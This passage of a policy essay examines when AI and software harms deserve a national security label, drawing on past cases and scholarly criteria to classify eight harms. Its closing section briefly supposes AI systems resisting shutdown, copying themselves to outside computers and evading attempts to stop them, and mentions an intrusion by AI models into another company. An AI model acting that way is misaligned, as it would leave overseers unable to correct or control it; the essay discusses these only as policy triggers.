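In September 2014 the Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The United States sent nearly 3,000 troops, who helped to build treatment centres in Liberia. But the outbreak had been under way for months and was already subsiding there when the centres opened. *The New York Times* found that the 11 centres had treated only 28 Ebola patients. The security label brought resources quickly, but it was applied too late for the beds to be ready when patients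 needed them.

Think Global Health argues that COVID-19 proved the security approach to pandemics "has become orthodoxy but has failed". By its account, American leaders of both parties called pandemics a national security priority for decades but put more effort into PEPFAR, the US program against HIV/AIDS, than into preparing for a pandemic. Rivalry with China then made health cooperation another area of competition, and the pandemic left Americans more divided over infectious disease.

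The security frame also brought gains in health policy. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $25 million for work on mRNA medicines, years before the company's COVID-19 vaccine. Operation Warp Speed, the programme that helped companies produce vaccines in less than a year, relied on military logistics and contracting. Security institutions were good at buying a defined product quickly, but they could not make people trust the vaccine or replace well-staffed local health departments. In AI policy, the same strengths would suit an emergency repair of government networks better than a long effort to make hospitals and schools use AI carefully.

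### Climate change as a security issue

Advocates hoped that the security label would win over conservatives and get climate change treated as an urgent threat. The UN Security Council first debated climate change in 2007. That year, a group of retired American officers called it a "threat multiplier", meaning that it would make existing conflicts worse. In 2021, President Biden put climate at the centre of American foreign and national security policy.

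The label got its best results in areas close to the military's own work. Hurricane Michael devastated Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, and rebuilding it to withstand stronger storms was expected to cost about $5 billion. A commander can see why that matters without taking a position on climate policy. Broader efforts made less progress. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on climate and security in December 2021, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in 2025. The label had not made the policy harder to reverse or produced the broad change in everyday behaviour that Deudney thought environmental protection required.

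### Does the label persuade people?

Survey experiments can test whether a security argument wins over reluctant people. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a message, so any difference in the groups' answers should come from the wording.

In December 2010, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave each person in a representative sample of 1,127 Americans one of three articles, which presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to produce hope and other emotions consistent with support for action. The security article appeared to backfire among people who already doubted or dismissed climate change, making them angry. The experiment mostly measured emotional reactions, so it doesn't show how many people would have changed their vote.

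In 2016 Aaron McCright and colleagues tested national security, economic opportunity, public health and Christian stewardship as arguments for acting on climate change. They had little or no effect on beliefs about climate change. A message denying climate change had a larger effect, reducing belief in it and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. Real debates include such messages, so an experiment that leaves them out may make any frame look stronger than it is.

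Patriotic appeals have worked better. In small experiments that Christopher Wolsko and colleagues also published in 2016, conservatives became noticeably more supportive of environmental protection after reading that it was a way to show love of country, respect authority and keep nature pure. That appeal differs from a warning about an enemy, and the experiments cannot show which part of the message worked.

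Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for AI in 2025 or 2026, by describing the same AI harm as a national security risk to some people and as a consumer or safety problem to others. Two recent surveys come close to the subject without answering the question:

- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between regulatory schemes whose features varied at random. On average they preferred safety to innovation, government to private authority, and international to national rules. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, which is awkward for anyone who expects a military subject to make people more nationalistic. But the survey varied how AI was used, not whether anyone called it a security risk.
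- *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Those who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive. Unexpectedly, so were those who saw greater risks in it. Fear of AI may lead some people to want their own army to have it, but a correlation cannot establish that.

*Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 1,249 American policy experts and 7,154 scientists were shown an imaginary grant proposal. The proposal had passed peer review, was unclassified and was not subject to export controls. Only the research field and the foreign partner's country varied. Among the policy experts, 68.2 per cent would have funded it unconditionally with a partner in Germany, compared with 27.6 per cent with a partner in China. Among scientists,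 the figure fell from 47.5 to 29.7 per cent.

Most of those who withheld unconditional support for the Chinese partnership wanted safeguards, such as checks for military links. Outright rejection rose from 2.3 to 12.6 per cent among the policy experts. The penalty appeared even in environmental science, where a military use is less obvious. The experiment varied the partner's country and never mentioned a security threat, so it tests people's associations with China rather than the effect of the security label. It does suggest that suspicion can spread well beyond sensitive technology without any new law, and that it mostly leads people to want extra conditions.

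### Which gains and costs recur

In all three fields, the security label was better at getting a problem onto the agenda than at keeping an effective policy in place. PEPFAR lasted longest, and it had advantages that had little to do with security, including affordable drugs and results that officials could measure by counting the patients treated. The China Initiative had no comparable measure, because prevented thefts leave no record. Efforts to deter spies from targeting AI have the same weakness, but efforts to repair software don't, since engineers can count the flaws they have fixed.

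The most consistent harm was a loss of trust among the people whose help the policy needed. American laboratories needed scientists of Chinese origin and vaccine makers needed Indonesia's virus samples, and both the scientists and Indonesia pulled back to some degree. Doctors needed people at risk of HIV to come forward for testing, and Elbe warned that stigma might keep them away. Defending software depends on similar help from foreign researchers who report flaws and from companies that admit they have been hacked.

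Other harms depended on who was in charge and what tools they used. Prosecutors could ruin a career before a court found any wrongdoing, as Chen's arrest showed, whereas health agencies spent most of the AIDS money on treatment. Using a security argument to fund hospital cyber defences puts individuals at much less risk than using one to investigate everyone with a foreign connection, even if officials use the same words for both.

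## Sorting AI and software harms by explicit criteria

A defensible test for the national security label has to cover the proposed measures as well as the danger, because so much depends on the tools officials choose. Nobody has written a standard test for AI, but scholars of ethics, foreign policy and international law have developed most of the criteria it would need.

### Floyd's conditions for just securitisation

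The Copenhagen School explained how issues become security matters but not when they should. Rita Floyd, a security scholar, took up that question by adapting the just war tradition, centuries of thought about when war is permissible and how to fight it. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarises the resulting theory. Someone may start to use exceptional security measures only if five conditions hold:

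1. An objective existential threat exists, meaning a danger likely enough to destroy something or its essential character.
2. The thing under threat deserves protection because it meets basic human needs.
3. The people proposing the measures sincerely intend to protect it.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm, counting only the good of removing the stated threat.
5. The measures are more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives.

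While in force, the measures must address only that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Officials must end them as soon as the threat is gone, preferably with a public declaration, and should repair relationships to keep the problem from returning. If the measures never met the conditions, officials must end them immediately.

Some of these conditions would affect current disputes. A government that banned foreign routers to stop espionage could not count new jobs in domestic factories as a benefit, because jobs were not the stated reason. Floyd's conditions are so strict that, by her own account, possibly no real case has ever met them. Meeting them only permits a government to act. In her later book, Floyd asks when states have a duty to use emergency measures, according to BISA's *Author meets critics* (2024), the programme note for a conference discussion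 of the book.

Floyd's conditions are looser about what can be threatened. Jessica Wolfendale, a philosopher responding to Floyd, argues that white supremacy is an existential threat to African Americans because it denies many of them physical safety and adequate health care. If she is right, someone could argue that the theory covers biased software as part of a larger pattern. But a group of people would then need the protection, and the state might be part of the threat. Floyd's theory can therefore help people judge emergency measures, but it doesn't settle which dangers are *national* security risks.

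Paul Roe, another security scholar, objects that security policy often involves no exceptional harm. In his example of a wave of burglaries, police can arrest the burglars, homeowners can fit alarms, or a youth centre can teach the young people involved skills that lead to jobs. Only the arrests rely on force. A government facing AI-assisted hacking has a similar range of choices and needs a special justification mainly for the coercive ones.

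### The Princeton threshold

The Working Group on State Security and Transnational Threats, part of the Princeton Project on National Security, met in 2005 to decide which dangers other than war between states belonged on the American security agenda. It identified six things that national security policy protects: economic prosperity, continuity of government, the nation's ideology, military capability, the population's well-being and territory. Because nearly any problem affects one of these, the group included only dangers capable of causing "extraordinary damage" to at least one.

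The group judged the damage by four indicators:

- the scale of the direct material and psychological impact
- how fast the threat moves and spreads
- how long the threat and its effects last
- whether the country can respond adequately and keep doing so

One member of the group proposed exact numerical limits, but most members worried that these would exclude some serious dangers and leave too little room for judgment. Four dangers met the criteria: conventional terrorism by global networks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, highly infectious pandemics and dependence on foreign oil. Drug trafficking, environmental degradation and failed states did not, though the group considered them important problems for foreign policy.

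The choice of pandemics looks good after COVID-19. The choice of foreign oil looks weaker, because the United States has exported more petroleum than it has imported since 2020. Any such list needs regular review. The group also concluded that traditional military and intelligence responses were inadequate even for the dangers that met its criteria, so a danger can deserve the label without being mainly the responsibility of security agencies.

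### Heath's question about power

The law professor J. Benton Heath looked at who gains when someone makes a security claim. In a 2022 article he distinguished four approaches, which Anghie summarises in *Introduction to the Symposium on J. Benton Heath, "Making Sense of Security"*. The last column applies them to an AI model that is good at hacking.

| Approach | What it treats as security | Who tends to gain influence | Example |
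|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Dangers to the state that may call for force or emergency measures | The executive, armed forces and intelligence agencies | The NSA decides who may use the model |
| Widened | Other grave dangers too, such as climate change | Specialists in those fields | Hospital engineers help to plan defences |
| Discursive | A claim that people can challenge, often to move away from threat and response | Critics and others outside government | Independent researchers dispute how unusual the model is |
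| Pluralist | What communities themselves say would make them safe | People whom conventional security policy has ignored or harmed | Countries without access demand the same defensive tools |

Giving more people a say does not guarantee a milder policy. One contributor to the symposium that Anghie introduces describes how think tanks and other organisations joined governments in programmes against violent extremism. Families, schools and religious groups helped provide security, and the programmes reached further into private life than the police could have alone.

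Expanding the definition of national security is not always an abuse. Heath (2019), in *National Security and Economic Globalization*, compares the American security strategy of 1987, which concentrated on the Soviet Union, with that of 2015, which listed disease and climate change among the top risks without ranking them. He is troubled by this expansion but thinks that calling climate change a security issue brought it needed attention. He is more concerned about individuals' rights. Since the 1990s governments have increasingly aimed sanctions at named people instead of whole states, so they can now freeze one person's bank account on the basis of a security finding.

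### Five questions

The following questions combine these ideas. Neither Floyd, Heath nor the Princeton group proposed them in this form.

1. **Source.** Is a hostile actor trying to harm the state, or is there a comparable danger to essential functions such as electricity, health care or government?
2. **Damage.** How large and how likely is it, after allowing for every uncertain step between the harm and the state?
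3. **Powers.** Does the response require something only security institutions can do, such as spying on a foreign military?
4. **Regulator.** Can an ordinary regulator, police force or court handle the harm competently and in time?
5. **Measures.** Are the proposed measures proportionate, open to independent review and limited in time?

A harm is a national security risk if it has the right kind of source and more than a remote chance of doing extraordinary damage. The answers to the questions about powers and regulators then determine who should handle it, and Heath's concern about influence matters most at this step. The question about measures applies whoever is in charge, because a civilian department can also overreach.

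The table gives the results for eight harms.

| Harm | Source | Damage | Need for security powers | Ordinary authority | National security risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attack on a power grid | Hostile actor and essential function | Severe and plausible | High | Energy regulators, for prevention | Yes |
| Theft of model weights | Sometimes a foreign state | Depends on the model | High if a state is involved | Police and courts | Yes, for the most dangerous models |
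| Help with biological weapons | Hostile user | Possibly catastrophic, likelihood disputed | Moderate | Health and trade agencies, for prevention | Yes |
| Ordinary ransomware | Criminals | Serious for victims | Low | Police and data regulators | No |
| Deepfake fraud | Criminals | Serious for victims | Low | Police, banks and consumer agencies | No |
| Biased hiring software | Neither | Unjust, but remote from the state | None | Employment regulators and courts | No |
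| Chatbot harm to minors | Neither | Grave for some families | None | Consumer regulators and courts | No |
| Job loss | Neither | Possibly very large | None | Labour, tax and welfare authorities | No |

### The three harms that qualify

**An AI-aided attack on a power grid** is the clearest case of a national security risk. On 29 December 2025 intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, according to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. They disrupted communication with the grid operator, but the electricity kept flowing. AI that finds weaknesses faster would make a more damaging attack easier. Tracing a foreign military unit and disrupting its servers takes intelligence agencies. But CERT Polska found that the intruders got in through equipment without basic protections such as a second login step, and an energy regulator can require those. People could reasonably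 disagree about retaliation, particularly when nobody is sure who was responsible.

**Theft of model weights**, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, qualifies if a foreign state steals a model that it could use for serious attacks. Anyone with the weights can run the model without its maker's controls. A theft for commercial gain, or of a model with no unusual abilities, is an ordinary crime. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had not stolen weights, but the verdict shows that courts can deal with a theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Preventing such a theft may require secret intelligence about who is planning it. People mainly disagree about how long a stolen model stays valuable when open-weight models catch up within months.

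**Help with biological weapons** qualifies because the possible harm is so large, although its likelihood is harder to judge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result offers little reassurance about current ones. Someone who thinks practical laboratory skill will remain the main obstacle could reasonably rank this danger lower. Even then, a small chance of an engineered pandemic would justify screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a civilian agency can oversee that screening.

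### Crimes that occasionally reach the state

**Ordinary ransomware** does not qualify as a national security risk. A gang that locks a company's files and demands payment is hostile to its victim but usually indifferent to the state, and police can investigate it without emergency powers. Attacks on essential services are harder to classify. In June 2025 a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a blood-testing company, had contributed to a patient's death in 2024. A single attack like this is a terrible crime but does not meet the threshold. An attack that stopped blood tests across the country for weeks would qualify because it would threaten an essential function, even if the gang wanted only money. Reasonable people will disagree about the threshold, and some would include an attack on a single hospital.

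**Deepfake fraud** is also a matter for the police and banks in most cases. A cloned voice that persuades a grandmother to send money does not endanger the country, and even if there were millions of such calls, better bank checks should come before involving intelligence agencies. But the purpose of a deception can make it a security matter. In July 2025 the State Department warned that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor was trying to reach officials and perhaps obtain their secrets, so counterintelligence officers had good reason to investigate. Because both deceptions used much the same technique, a law that treated all deepfakes as security threats would be too broad.

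### Serious harms that do not qualify

**Biased hiring software** fails both the source and damage criteria. Researchers at the University of Washington reported in November 2025 that people who chose job candidates with the help of a biased AI system largely copied its bias. Requiring a human to make the final decision is therefore a poor safeguard. Employment regulators can require tests of the software and compare its rejection rates across groups. Security agencies have no powers that would help with either task. The best counterargument is that long-term discrimination weakens a nation's cohesion, but that argument relies on a long causal chain, and similar reasoning would make nearly anything a security issue.

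**Chatbot harm to minors** can be fatal, and withholding the national security label does not mean it matters less than espionage. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission used its ordinary power to demand information, ordering seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Regulators and courts can go further by requiring age checks, crisis procedures and compensation. If they respond too slowly, lawmakers should give them more staff and clearer duties. The label could apply if a foreign government deliberately used a chatbot to recruit or endanger children.

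**Job loss** is the hardest of these to exclude. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. The Princeton working group counted economic prosperity among the things that national security protects, and sudden mass unemployment could meet its threshold. Nobody has shown damage on that scale yet. If it happened, the government would need unemployment pay, taxes and retraining, which security agencies don't provide. Someone who expects AI to replace most workers within a few years could reasonably call job loss a national security risk, but the label would do little to improve the response.

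### A worked comparison of two measures

Suppose a government fears that intruders will attack hospitals through foreign-made AI software. It could ban all such software or require every supplier to pass independent tests, repair flaws quickly and let hospitals keep working offline. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Without either measure, the expected harm is $1 billion a year.

| | Broad ban | Targeted safety rule |
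|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm avoided | 60% | 45% |
| Harm avoided per year | $600 million | $450 million |
| Cost imposed per year | $900 million | $150 million |
| Harm avoided minus cost | −$300 million | +$300 million |
| Cost per dollar of harm avoided | $1.50 | $0.33 |

The ban prevents more attacks than the rule, so a minister could truthfully call it the stronger protection. It might even meet Floyd's success condition, but it fails the proportionality condition because it does more harm than good. Compared with the rule, the ban would avoid another $150 million of harm at an extra cost of $750 million, or $5 for each extra dollar of harm avoided.

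If the percentages and costs stay the same, the ban becomes the better choice once the expected harm exceeds $5 billion a year. With H as the expected yearly harm in millions of dollars, the ban's net benefit is 0.60H − 900 and the rule's is 0.45H − 150, and these are equal when H is 5,000. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe would bring the expected harm to that point. Two people who disagree only about the chance of catastrophe could therefore reasonably support different measures.

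Estimates in money leave out some of what matters, including deaths, lost privacy and who bears the losses. A ban that closed small rural hospitals might be unacceptable even if its estimated benefits to the country exceeded its costs. Still, if officials had to publish their estimates, a court or legislature could check them, and a fixed expiry date would make officials compare the forecast with what happened.

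### Emergencies

Ian Loader, a criminologist responding to Floyd, doubts that officials would use a test like hers in a crisis. He argues that people who believe disaster is near do not want to gather evidence and compare possible futures. They may also deny that they are treating the issue as exceptional, and therefore that the test applies to them.

Officials can answer most of the five questions before a crisis. An energy ministry can decide in advance what kind of attack on the grid would justify emergency orders, who would issue them and what evidence they would need. During an attack, officials would have to establish only that essential services were in immediate danger and that the order was likely to help. They could compare drawbacks in detail when the order came up for renewal a few weeks later. A legislature can deal with Loader's point about denial by attaching the test to particular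 powers, such as the power to shut down a model, so that it applies whatever officials call their action.

The main risk of acting first is that the review never happens. Heath cites an emergency over migration from Cuba that President Obama proclaimed in 2016 and that was still in force three years later. An emergency order should therefore lapse unless someone outside the issuing agency agrees to extend it.

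### Harms that change category

A correct classification can become wrong within months because problems can combine and grow quickly. The Princeton working group called this the "breakout" potential of transnational problems. For example, a failing state might pose no danger to the United States by itself but could contribute to a wider crisis in an important region.

Governments can prepare for this without labeling every problem in advance by naming the evidence that would change a classification, such as a ransomware campaign that closes hospitals in several regions at once. The police would keep the case while intelligence agencies investigated whether a foreign state was behind it. A danger should also lose the national security label when repairs reduce it or new evidence shows that it is smaller than officials thought. Drezner's account of why issues rarely leave the security agenda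 suggests that officials will find removing the label harder than adding it.

### Loss of control without an enemy

A strict test of hostile intent would exclude the danger that an AI system causes a disaster no one intended, which some researchers consider the gravest danger of all. Floyd avoids the problem by recognising three kinds of threat: those that someone intends, those that people cause without meaning harm, and those that arise without human action. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she cites the response to COVID-19 as evidence that governments do not reserve emergency measures for terrorism and other deliberate threats.

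The question about source includes dangers to essential functions, so nobody has to decide whether an AI system can have hostile intentions. A system that resisted shutdown and disabled a national payment network would qualify because of what it did. The intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face would not qualify, because it affected one company and did no extraordinary damage. It was still a good reason to require incident reports and better containment.

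The question about damage counts the likelihood of harm as well as harm already done. This addresses the objection that waiting for visible damage is too dangerous because a sufficiently capable system might leave no chance to respond. Tests that showed a model copying itself to outside computers and evading attempts to stop it could justify an emergency order before any disaster. Engineers and civilian regulators would probably understand the failure best. Security agencies would be needed mainly if copies reached servers abroad or a foreign government refused to shut them down.
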